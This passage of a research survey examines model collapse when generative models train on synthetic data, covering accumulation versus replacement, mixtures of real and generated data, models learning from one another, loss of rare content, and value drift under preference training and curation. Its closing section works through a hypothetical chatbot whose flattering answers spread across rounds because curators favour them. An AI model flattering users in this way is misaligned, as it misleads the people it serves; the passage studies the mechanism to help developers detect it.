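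Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, went back to three settings in which Shumailov and colleagues had found collapse, and tried accumulate in each. For the Gaussian they worked out where the process ends up. If each round adds n samples, the average variance settles at

σ₀² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n),

where σ₀² is the original variance. In the earlier model of adult heights, with 100 samples a round, the variance loses only 1.6% in the long run, whereas under replace it goes to zero. The standard deviation falls only from 10 cm to about 9.9 cm, and the mean typically ends up 1.3 cm from where it started, instead of about 10 cm. If the mean hasn't moved, about one person in 46 is still above 190 cm, compared with one in 44 at the start. In this case, then, keeping the old data preserves the tail as well as the average.

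Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all far larger than the TinyStories models. They used about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's collection of instructions and responses. Over ten generations, the loss on real data rose in the replace setting and stayed stable in the accumulate setting.

### When each model trains on a fixed amount of data

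One objection to accumulating data is that each generation takes more compute to train than the last. The 20th model trains on 20 times as much data as the first. A developer might not have enough compute for that, especially if the amount of synthetic text grows faster than computing power.

Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a method in between, which keeps all the data in the pool but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. If each model trains on 12,500 examples, about 625 of them are original at generation 20 and about 125 at generation 100. They tested it in five settings: the three above, linear regression, and pretraining on TinyStories. In every setting, the loss on real data ended up between those of the other two methods. It usually levelled off, but at a higher value than under accumulate.

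Dey and Donoho simulated a million chains of the same method for 100 generations each, using the median to estimate the centre of a bell curve. The error seemed to stabilise, but they say they can't tell whether it converges or keeps growing slowly.

Synthetic data can also be harmful even when the loss is stable. In a separate test, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding around 1,000 synthetic ones helped slightly. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse. Sometimes deleting all the synthetic examples helped more than doubling the number of real ones.

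### Errors that push the same way every time

The π²/6 bound depends on each generation's error being random. A random error is as likely to push the model one way as the other, so errors from different generations partly cancel. This is why each batch adds only 1/g² to the squared error. If the errors all push in the same direction, each batch adds an error proportional to 1/g, and the total grows without limit.

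Kazdan and colleagues found such a case in their third setting, kernel density estimation. This method puts a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves. To generate a new point, it picks an old one and moves it by a random amount, so each batch is a little more spread out than the data it came from. If h is each curve's width, the batch at round g increases the variance of the whole pool by h²/g. The total increase is about 6.5h² after 1,000 rounds and about 13h² after a million.

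The spread grows extremely slowly, and in experiments over 100 generations the loss stayed fairly stable. Sometimes it even fell, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. The spread also provably stops growing if the curves get narrower as the dataset grows, which is how statisticians normally use the method. Still, this is a clear example of a model getting worse without limit while all the real data stays in the pool.

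The same calculation works for a preference for typical outputs, such as the one that cut the height model's variance by 30% a round under replace. Under accumulate with large batches, the round-g batch cuts the pool's variance by only 30% divided by g. That leaves 63% of the original variance after five rounds and 28% after 100, whereas replace leaves 17% after five. Keeping the real data makes this loss much slower, but the variance still approaches zero.

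A decline this slow could easily go unnoticed in experiments of four or ten generations, particularly if longer training improves the later models at the same time. It may also explain why the face model's error kept rising, since autoencoders tend to smooth away detail in the same way every time.

### What the guarantee requires

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, look for conditions that guarantee that accumulating data prevents collapse. They study maximum likelihood, the principle behind most language-model training, which chooses the model that makes the training data most probable. Dey and Donoho had fixed the number of generations and let the dataset grow without limit. This also fixed the share of real data, so their result can't show what happens as that share shrinks towards zero.

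Barzilai and Shamir prove that the model at generation g stays close to the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every round adds at least

n ≥ c · (log g + 1)² · log²(7dg/δ)

samples. Here d is the number of parameters and c is a constant that depends on the type of model. Once n is large enough, the bound on the error shrinks like 1/√n and does not depend on g at all. The requirement on n also grows slowly. For a model with one parameter and a 95% guarantee, going from 10 generations to a million takes about 135 times as many samples per round.

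The theorem assumes that the model is smooth, meaning that a small change in its parameters makes only a small change in the probabilities it assigns. Barzilai and Shamir give an example of what can happen without this assumption, in which the real data consists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter α, which is zero for the true distribution. If α is above zero, the model moves a little probability to the range between 2 and 3. It spreads half of that evenly across the range and puts the other half in a single spike, which narrows extremely fast as α grows.

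The first model learns from n real numbers. The largest of them falls just short of 1, so the best fit has α slightly above zero, at around 1/(2n). This model is almost perfect, but it gives numbers between 2 and 3 a probability of about 1/(4n), so about one in five batches of n generated numbers will contain at least one of them. When that happens, the second model can give the stray number an extremely high likelihood by raising α and putting a very narrow spike on it. The second model is then badly wrong, even though half of its training data is real.

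In this example, the type of model has to change with the size of the dataset. The second example uses a single type of model for datasets of any size, and the number of rounds collapse takes can then grow as slowly as log log n, which is about 3 for a billion samples.

Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial, and they doubt that a counterexample could exist without such extreme sensitivity. They also think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. This seems optimistic. The theorem requires every change to the parameters to have some effect on the output, but large networks usually have many different parameter settings that produce the same output. It also requires that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and that the synthetic data is a plain random sample from the model. Developers routinely break the last condition by sampling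 with top-p or a low temperature.

### How much new real data is enough?

All of these results assume that real data stops arriving after the first round. On the web, people keep writing, but a developer can't reliably separate their text from a model's. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for the Gaussian. Each round adds a batch of real and generated samples to the pool, and training doesn't distinguish between them.

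They find an exact condition for success. Let f_g be the real share of the batch at round g, and w_g the share of the whole pool that this batch makes up. The fitted curve converges to the true one if, and only if, the sum

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

grows without limit. With batches of equal size, w_g is roughly 1/g. Any fixed real share is then enough, even 1%, because the sum of 0.01/g has no limit. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, stresses that a fixed share is sufficient but not necessary, and the formula agrees. The real share can even shrink to zero if it does so slowly enough, for example as 1/log g.

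If the share of real data shrinks as 1/√g, the model still settles on the wrong answer because synthetic samples outnumber the real ones so heavily. This happens even though the total amount of real data grows without limit. If no new real data arrives, the average squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its first-generation value, regardless of batch size. Sampling error therefore can't easily explain the rapid decline that Martínez and colleagues saw with very large batches.

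Convergence can also be hopelessly slow. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, halving the squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, just as it would with purely real data. Above one half, it gets much harder:

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| under 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

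So the guarantee that 1% of real data is enough has no practical value. The 35% share that Dolezal and colleagues estimated for new websites in mid-2025 is below one half, but it is rising. There is no particular reason to expect a language model to have the same threshold as a bell curve, but the synthetic share of new data probably also has a large effect on how fast a language model learns.

Turgeman and Tirer tested it on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They started with 5,000 real images and added 5,000 images a round until the pool held 45,000. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The first model scored 33.8. The score improved to 9.7 with only real images added, and to 13.5 with 25% synthetic images in each batch. With only synthetic images added, it worsened to 39.7,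 by smaller steps towards the end.

With 75% synthetic images, the score fell to about 27 by the third round and then stopped improving, although the theory predicts continued improvement. The pool contained 15,000 real images by the end, and a model trained on that many real images alone scored 13.8, so discarding the synthetic images would have roughly halved the score. The comparison isn't quite fair, because from the fourth round on, the team kept training the previous model in the 75% case instead of starting from scratch as they did in the others. They also ran each chain only once. Still, the very large gap supports their conclusion that detecting synthetic data is most valuable when it makes up most of what developers collect.

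### When equal treatment is the problem

Accumulating data usually means giving every example the same weight. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that this is often a mistake. When all the new data is synthetic, estimating an average from the whole pool leads to a squared error of up to π²/6 (about 1.645) times that of the first model. Ignoring all data after the first round would keep the error at the first model's level. In this simple setting, the π²/6 bound therefore limits the damage from adding synthetic data, but adding it brings no benefit.

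A classifier that gives real and generated labels equal weight can stay wrong permanently. Suppose a model sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and one poisonous species makes up 1% of all mushrooms. A first dataset of 100 mushrooms has a 37% chance of missing that species, which would leave the model to guess. Suppose it guesses "edible". From then on, each new mushroom is labeled either by the previous model or by an expert who is always right. The next model trains on all the labels so far and, for this species, predicts whichever label is more common.

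If 75% of new labels come from the model, the wrong labels' lead tends to grow. The expert's labels can still take the lead early on by luck, but the chance that they never catch up is 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 50%. In that case the model labels the species edible forever, even though correct labels arrive in every round and nobody deletes any data. If the model supplies half of the new labels or fewer, the expert's labels are certain to catch up eventually.

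This result looks very different from the one for the Gaussian, where any fixed share of real data was enough. The results differ because an average moves a little with every real sample, whereas a majority vote doesn't change until the real labels are in the majority. The mistake affects only 1% of mushrooms, so it would hardly raise the average error.

Amin and colleagues also prove that better algorithms can solve the problem for any synthetic share below 100%. One of them occasionally releases a model that labels at random. In the next round, the synthetic labels favour neither answer, so the expert's labels make the correct one more likely to prevail. The other algorithm is more practical. Its developer knows how the previous model labels every mushroom, so any label that disagrees must have come from the expert. If the previous model always says "edible" for a species, a single "poisonous"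 label shows that it was wrong. This only works if the expert never makes mistakes and the developer knows which model produced the synthetic labels. A developer using text scraped from the web doesn't know whether the human-written text is free of mistakes, or which of many companies' models produced the rest.

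## What the two sides disagree about: definitions, data handling and rare content

Two research teams have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In the experiment it shows, Alemohammad and colleagues kept all the real face photographs and added a growing pool of generated ones. The distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because the later models were worse than the first. Gerstgrasser's team said it was evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. *Position* uses the case to argue that much of the dispute is about how collapse is defined. Both descriptions are correct if the distance really does settle at twice its starting value.

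### Eight meanings of collapse

*Position* identified eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Many of the papers never stated a definition, and some changed theirs partway through. Three of the four people who wrote *Position* had also worked on *Collapse or Thrive?*, which defends accumulating data, so they aren't neutral. The list of definitions is still useful for sorting the results so far.

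| What counts as collapse | When each generation replaces the data | When the real data stays |
|---|---|---|
| A rapid, severe rise in average error | Yes, in small models of children's stories | Not in most tests |
| Any rise in average error compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes, up to 64% in linear regression |
| Average error that grows without limit | Yes, in linear regression | No in regression; yes, extremely slowly, in fixed-width kernel density estimation |
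| Variety that shrinks to nothing | Yes, for the bell curve | No with random sampling; yes, slowly, if developers favour typical outputs |
| A change in how fast error falls as data grows | Yes, it stops falling if the tail is missing | It stalls, then falls again as real examples build up |
| Whole types of content that vanish or blend together | Yes, the autoencoder drew a single face | Major differences between faces survived |
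| Rare content that vanishes | Yes, rare words die out | Glasses seemed to vanish from generated faces |
| Content that the real data would never contain | Yes, jackrabbits with blue tails | Yes, in Barzilai and Shamir's artificial example |

Nearly everyone agrees about the middle column. The disputes are about the right-hand column, where the answer changes from row to row.

Even a single process can give conflicting answers. For the closed loop of bell curves, Shumailov and colleagues proved that the average squared distance from the original curve grows without limit. *Position* attributes this growth to the drifting mean rather than the vanishing tail. In the earlier model of adult heights, the average squared error of the mean rises by 1 cm² every round. In a typical chain, though, the mean settles and the developer loses variety.

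The definitions also imply very different timescales. If language models worked like simple word counts, the time until only one outcome was left would grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. *Position* estimates that, with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Yet under the replace setup, some rare words vanish in the first round.

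*Position* predicts that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit when developers add synthetic data to real data. But it also predicts that some rare content will disappear, and says nobody knows how much or how quickly. So the two sides are closer on rare content than their papers' titles suggest, though they still disagree about how much harm a given share of synthetic data does.

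### How much synthetic data is harmful?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They use linear regression again, but their main result has no loop. A fixed share p of the n training examples is synthetic. Real house prices follow one set of weights, and synthetic prices follow a slightly different set. When there are many more examples than features, the error on real houses is roughly

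σ² · d/n + p² · c²

where σ² and d are again the noise variance and the number of features, and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic and the real price of the same house, leaving out the noise. The first term shrinks as n grows. The second is the extra error from synthetic data, and it stays the same however large the dataset becomes.

Suppose there are 10 features and c² is half the noise variance. With 10% synthetic data, the error can't fall below 0.5% of the noise variance, and the extra term becomes the larger one after about 2,000 sales. With 1%, those figures are 0.005% and about 200,000 sales. So 1% synthetic data eventually stops the improvement, but at an error 10,000 times lower than with purely synthetic data.

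The formula compares a mixture of n examples with n real ones. Developers usually face a different choice, because they have a certain amount of real data and want to know whether to add synthetic data to it. The same formula can answer that question. Adding synthetic data helps if

σ² · d/n_real > p · c²,

that is, if the error from the real data alone is larger than p · c². With 100 real sales, adding 100 synthetic ones helps if c² is below about 20% of the noise variance. With 10,000 real sales and as many synthetic ones, c² has to be below about 0.2%. This matches what Kazdan and colleagues saw with Gemma as the number of real examples grew.

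The claim that any lasting share of synthetic data stops improvement holds only if c² doesn't shrink toward zero as datasets grow. If the synthetic prices come from earlier regression models, c² is those models' accumulated random error, which shrinks when they train on more data. After three rounds of models, each fitted to 1,000 sales, c² is only about 3% of the noise variance. The claim therefore requires a flaw that more data doesn't remove, such as a bias toward typical outputs or a generator too simple for its data.

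*Position* replies that keeping the old data can still stop the error from growing without limit. A model can be permanently worse than one trained only on real data and still not get worse every generation.

*Strong Model Collapse* also contains a calculation that supports this reply. Dohmatob and colleagues have each model generate a share p of the next model's data, and the rest is real. The original flaw is then multiplied by p² each round, and the error settles at 1/(1 − p²) times the error from n real examples. The error is a third higher when half the data is synthetic, and about five times as high when 90% is. The error keeps rising every round, as it does under replace, only when the real share tends to zero.

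Even with this recovery, the synthetic data may not be worth using. In a test with five rounds and half real data, the error fell at the normal rate as the datasets grew, but the loop did consistently worse than a model trained on the real half alone. The formula predicts a modest benefit once the original flaw has faded. Giving synthetic examples less weight didn't help either in a single-round test with 10,000 real examples and 100 features, where the best weight for them was about zero.

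The evidence from neural networks is more limited. In tests on handwritten digits, small networks stopped improving as the synthetic share rose. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with stories from an earlier GPT-2. They generated the synthetic stories by random sampling, without top-p truncation, and removed obviously bad ones. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement, but the researchers only expected a plateau and did not observe one.

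Model size also matters, but larger models do better in some cases and worse in others. In theory, the extra error is largest when a model has exactly as many adjustable weights as training examples, just enough to fit them all. In simulations with 500 examples, the largest models did best with good synthetic data, while medium-sized ones did best with poor data. Among GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories, the larger ones had lower loss below about 10 billion tokens, and the smaller ones did better above about 30 billion. Larger models can probably learn both the useful content and the flaws of synthetic data more thoroughly.

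### Models that learn from one another

In the cases covered so far, a developer who keeps enough real data can limit the damage. This changes when the synthetic data comes from another developer's training loop. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its output. They say a model has collapsed if its error, divided by the error it would have with the same amount of real data, grows without limit. This combines two of the eight definitions, since it uses both a comparison with real data and growth over time.

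Some sources in their network never change, such as human data or a model that its developer no longer updates. A group of models collapses if none of them learns from one of these stable sources, directly or indirectly. Any model that learns from such a group, even indirectly, also collapses.

Suppose three companies' chatbots train only on one another's answers, and a fourth company trains its model on a mixture of human text and one of those chatbots' answers. The fourth model also collapses, no matter how small a fixed share of its data comes from the chatbot. In a regression model, if half the data comes from a source whose squared error has grown to 20 times its original level, the learner inherits a quarter of that error, or five times the original level. Real data reduces the inherited error, but it still grows without limit because the source's error does.

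Whether models collapse can depend on a single link between them. In another example, four models learn from one another and from a fifth that never changes, and none of them collapses. If the fifth starts learning from one of the others, all five collapse, even though one of them also receives real data directly. The stable source can contain errors, because they stay fixed rather than growing.

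The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many rounds and assumes that datasets grow only slowly, if at all. A developer can't use it to predict how bad the fourth model will be after five rounds. But it does show why, to predict what will happen to its own model, a developer needs to know where the synthetic data came from as well as what share of its data is real.

*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of Llama 3.2, each with 1 billion parameters, trained partly on each other's outputs. Both models' original data included the same collection of books, but one also had science questions and the other had school maths problems. In each of 15 rounds, each model trained on 12,500 examples, half from its original data and half from the two models' latest outputs.

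Loss on each model's own subject barely changed, rising from 2.8 to 2.9 for science and from 1.2 to 1.3 for maths. Loss on the other model's subject fell from 2.0 to 1.4 for the science model and from 3.7 to 3.0 for the maths model, so each learned something from data it had never seen directly. But their answers became more alike. On the science questions, the similarity between them rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Without the exchange, it fell to 0.70.

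Neither model should collapse under Wu and colleagues' definition, because both keep returning to real data. Some of the convergence may be desirable, since two models that have learned the same subject should agree more often. But measuring only each model's loss would not have shown that the two were becoming less distinct.

### What averages can hide

Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong, and rare questions make up 1% of the total. If the next generation gets 9% of the common questions and all of the rare ones wrong, its average error falls to 9.9%, so it has improved by the usual measure.

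Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found that even counting a rare category can be misleading. They trained small image generators on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, with T-shirts as the common category and bags as the rare one, at 20%. Each generation trained on 72 new real images and 56 from the previous model, and the loop ran for six rounds. A separate classifier counted all the bags and also the typical ones, meaning those it recognised at least as confidently as the median real bag.

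In one version of the loop, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the compressed codes behind the synthetic images before the next model trained on them. Bags still made up more than 20% of the output in every round, but typical bags fell to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the noise. The noise made some shirts look so much like bags that the classifier labelled them as bags, and it made recognisable bags look odd. In an average round, it raised the share of bags among the synthetic images by 2.3 percentage points and cut the share of typical bags by 3.7 points.

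The missing images were the most recognisable bags rather than the strangest, so this isn't quite the loss of unusual content that the tail theory describes. The count of bags looked normal, but the problem did show up in another overall measure. The statistical distance between generated and real images was 20.5 with noise and 12.3 without it.

The loss also varied a lot between runs. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if typical bags ended below half their original share, which happened in 9% of runs without noise and 35% of runs with it. They also tried 16 noise-free settings, varying the amount of real data and the share of images that were bags (from 1.25% to 12.5%). In 15 of those settings, more than a fifth of the runs failed. The datasets were tiny, with only about 13 typical bags in 128 images. A language model's training data contains far more examples of most things,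 though not of the rarest.

They mainly wanted to predict such losses without running the whole loop. They trained models for a single round on datasets with different numbers of bags and recorded how many bags each model then produced. From this they calculated the probability of moving from any count to any other, and applied those probabilities six times. In the main image test, the predicted failure rates differed from the observed ones by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The average error was 10.8 points under the simpler assumption that each model copies the proportions in its training data.

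The method was also fairly accurate for nine of ten generators tested on simple two-dimensional data. It failed for the tenth, a type of diffusion model whose outputs drifted further from the real data every round, so a developer would have to check for this drift before relying on a one-round test.

Information can also disappear before training starts. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies *screening*, in which a researcher with thousands of possible predictors keeps only those that seem related to the outcome. If a model generates the outcomes, the researcher picks predictors that fit the relationships that model has learned. The final model can't use any relevant predictor the researcher drops at this stage, however well it is trained.

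Zhang and Chen's main test used Riboflavin, a dataset with 71 samples and measurements of 4,088 genes. Over several generations, a model relabelled the samples, and three screening methods chose genes using the new labels. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data. When each generation's labels replaced the previous ones, the chosen genes overlapped less and less with those chosen from real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real labels, so the choice of genes alone caused part of the decline.

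Keeping half the labels real generally reduced the damage. Accumulating all the labels gave the lowest prediction error of the three approaches when the final model also trained on recursive labels. But accumulation preserved the right genes less reliably for one screening method, which is based on mutual information.

In the simplest case of their theory, with unrelated predictors and no noise in the generated labels, replacing the data each generation eventually makes the screening random. If one gene out of 4,088 matters and the researcher keeps 50, the chance of keeping the right one drops to about 1.2%. Accumulation avoids this only if the relevant genes still rank above the others when screened against the pooled labels. If relationships between genes have reversed that ranking, more data makes the screening more certain to choose the wrong genes.

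Prediction error also rose in this study, so ordinary tests would have caught the problem. The study is about lost predictors, and it doesn't show that rare content can vanish while average error stays flat. It is relevant because it shows that keeping real data for the final model is not enough if synthetic data has already determined what that model can learn from.

### An outside check

Developers can also test synthetic data before using it by running generated code, comparing an answer with a known solution, or asking a person to judge it. In 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues mentioned several proposals for filtering or curating synthetic data, including one by Yunzhen Feng and others, but wrote that a rigorous study of how well these methods work was still lacking.

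Even a weak check could greatly reduce the buildup of errors. A simple calculation can assume that each model reproduces the error rate of its training data and adds one percentage point of new errors. If each generation's outputs replace the last and nothing is checked, the error rate reaches 20% after 20 rounds. A checker that lets through 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones misses most errors, but each round it multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct answers by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The error rate then levels off at about 3%.

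This works only if the checker adds information that the model lacks. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the proportion of wrong answers unchanged, and one that shares the model's mistakes could make them more common. The expert who labelled mushrooms in the previous section was an ideal outside checker.

The same calculation shows how a checker can reduce rare content. Suppose it accepts 90% of ordinary correct answers but only 60% of unusual correct ones, perhaps because they look suspicious. Under replace, the ratio of unusual to ordinary answers falls by a third every round, to about 13% of its original level after five. Accuracy could look excellent throughout. A check that prevents collapse by one definition can therefore cause it by another. Zhang and Chen cite a finding by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection of examples can speed up collapse.

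### Measurements that could settle the dispute

To find out whether synthetic data helps, a developer needs to compare three models: one trained on the available real data, one trained on the same real data plus synthetic data, and one trained on real data alone but with as much data in total as the second. Comparing the second model with the first shows whether adding synthetic data helped, and comparing it with the third shows how much performance is lost by adding synthetic data instead of more real data. Repeating both comparisons with larger datasets would show whether the synthetic data has a flaw that doesn't shrink as the datasets grow.

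Testing whether error keeps growing requires many generations with the same amount of training in each, because longer training can hide a slow decline. The developer should also record where the synthetic data came from, because a model with plenty of real data could still be learning from the output of someone else's models, each trained on the previous one's output without new real data.

For rare content, researchers would have to choose the rare items before the loop starts, then measure how much probability each model gives to real examples of them and count how often they appear in its output. Both tests are necessary because a model can still handle real examples of something it has almost stopped producing, like the glasses in the face experiment. Counting takes large samples, because an item that should appear once in 10,000 outputs will appear only about 20 times in 200,000, and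 about 10 times if it has become half as common.

A test of a checker should report separate acceptance rates for wrong answers, ordinary correct answers and unusual correct answers, because a single accuracy score would combine the errors the checker removes with the rare content it discards.

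## The view that values drift because rare dispositions vanish and favoured ones are selected

A model passes on its dispositions partly through its outputs, so recursive training that changes the mix of outputs may also change how later models behave. This could happen in two ways. Rare behaviour may be absent from the next training set, much as rare words disappear through neutral drift. Selection may also spread the behaviour that people and filters favour, and it can work much faster than drift because it pushes in the same direction every round.

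### Rare views and rare situations

Language models already give a narrower range of moral reasons than people do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 verdicts from other users. They asked language models to judge the same dilemmas, then sorted the models' and users' reasons into 60 values, such as autonomy and honesty. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

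The other 50 values share the remaining mentions, averaging 0.37% each for the models and 1.3% each for people. The chance that a sample of 500 mentions omits a typical one of these values is about 16% if models write it and about 0.1% if people do. A model that learns from its predecessor's moral advice would therefore start with a thin tail of rare values, and neutral drift would thin it further.

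That last step is an inference, because Russo and colleagues tested existing models once and trained no new models on their answers. The human reasons also came from many different people, so some of the gap is unsurprising. But pooling verdicts from several companies' models brought them only slightly closer to people's. The pooled share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for the best single models. The gap was largest for dilemmas on which people disagreed most.

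Losing examples of conduct in rare, high-stakes situations affects a model differently from losing a rare word. When text never mentions ferrets, a model trained on it learns that "My pet is a" never ends in "ferret". Refusals can go missing too. If requests for help with a nerve agent come once in a million conversations, a sample of 500,000 has a 61% chance of containing no refusal of one. But a model trained without such requests learns nothing directly about how to answer them, so its answer will depend on what it has learned from other refusals and on the weights it started from.

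Developers also write safety examples for training, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so dangerous requests can be far more common in training than in ordinary use. The theorems about vanishing words therefore don't show that refusals will vanish, but they are a reason to check whether they do, especially where a developer relies on samples of ordinary conversations.

### How preference training narrows opinion

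There is more direct evidence that training on preferences reduces minority views. Most of it concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference training with a reward model. A penalty ties the new model to a reference model, with a strength set by β as in DPO. In theory, the best possible result gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

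where π_ref is the reference model's probability and r is the reward.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, first consider training without a penalty for departing from the reference model. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, the model that earns the most reward always gives the majority's answer. The penalty prevents this, but it also brings in the reference model's biases. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives A only 10% of the time. If β, the weight of the penalty, is 1, the trained model gives A about 14% of the time, even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly.

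In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*, the reference model gives an answer almost no probability and training does not change that. They checked Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B for the conditions that produce this. Given two random answers to the same prompt, the reference model usually put nearly all the probability on one of them, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra word lowers an answer's probability. If so, the test is weak evidence about whether minority opinions disappear.

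A small β causes the opposite problem by exaggerating the majority's preference. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a share p of people prefer an answer, RLHF and DPO both multiply that answer's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to p^(1/β). They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β is 0.1, an 80% majority gets its answer 99.9999% of the time and a 55% majority gets its answer 88% of the time. If β is 0.01, even a 51% majority gets its answer 98% of the time.

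Real training usually stops well short of this theoretical result, and the outcome depends heavily on what the preferences are about. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, throughout training. Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances the most. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When they trained it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, its supportive answers rose by 15 points.

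These shifts matched the data: 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the sampled Alpaca examples were supportive. Models wrote the answers in both datasets, and neither was made mainly to teach political stances. This is good evidence that stances can pass from one model to another through ordinary synthetic data, at least over a single generation.

Preference training on two standard datasets changed the stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same side and differed in style. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which seems an understatement for climate change, where support rose by 20 points with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and by 27 with SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides and marked the supportive ones as preferred,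 DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, while PPO still barely changed it. So the formulas overstate the change when curators mostly care about tone or length, and the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the data.

A model trained to favour one view may first stop expressing the opposing view by default, then lose the ability to express it on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of training. With further training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side.

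The final Llama models could hardly recognise or follow the other side, but a short round of training on recognition questions raised both abilities to over 90% on new questions. The models mostly kept their trained preference. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, which may explain part of the recovery. A successor that starts from these weights could probably recover the other side in the same way. One trained from scratch on the model's ordinary answers would get almost no examples of that side, though the study did not train such a successor.

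### What happens when people keep the outputs they like

People also select outputs without meaning to train anything. The image generator Midjourney offers four versions of each picture, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users chose to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens if each new model trains only on outputs chosen this way.

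They assume that a curator sees K outputs, x₁ to x_K, and picks output x_k with probability

e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_K))),

where the reward r measures how much the curator likes an output. If K is very large and the next model reproduces the chosen outputs perfectly, the probability of an output x changes from one round to the next as

p_new(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)) / E[e^r].

Here E[e^r] is the average of e^r over everything the current model produces. An output becomes more common if its e^r is above that average and rarer if it is below.

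Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 2% of its answers, and flattery has a reward advantage of 0.5. With this modest advantage, a curator choosing between a flattering answer and a plain one picks the flattering one 62% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten rounds, the odds have risen from 1:49 to about 3:1, so 75% of the answers are flattering. If flattery had a disadvantage of 0.5 instead, it would fall to about one answer in 7,300 after ten rounds.

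The result depends heavily on K, because a curator who sees only two or four answers often has no flattering answer to pick. The table applies the rule to the same example.

| Rounds | Choosing from 2 answers | Choosing from 4 | Choosing from very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | 16% | 42% | 75% |
| 20 | 67% | 97% | 99.8% |

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

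((K − 1)/K) · Var[e^r] / e^(r*),

where Var is the variance and r* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. Selection therefore works fastest when outputs differ most in how much people like them. In the flattery example, the variance is about 13 times as large when half the answers are flattering as when 2% are. With very large K, flattery gains only about one percentage point in the first round but 12 in the eighth. A developer who checked after one or two rounds could easily conclude that nothing much was happening.

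In the long run, only outputs with the highest reward remain, so the variance in reward goes to zero. These outputs keep their original proportions, so curation doesn't change the balance between two kinds of answer that curators like equally. But a kind of answer that nobody dislikes will vanish if curators like another kind slightly more.

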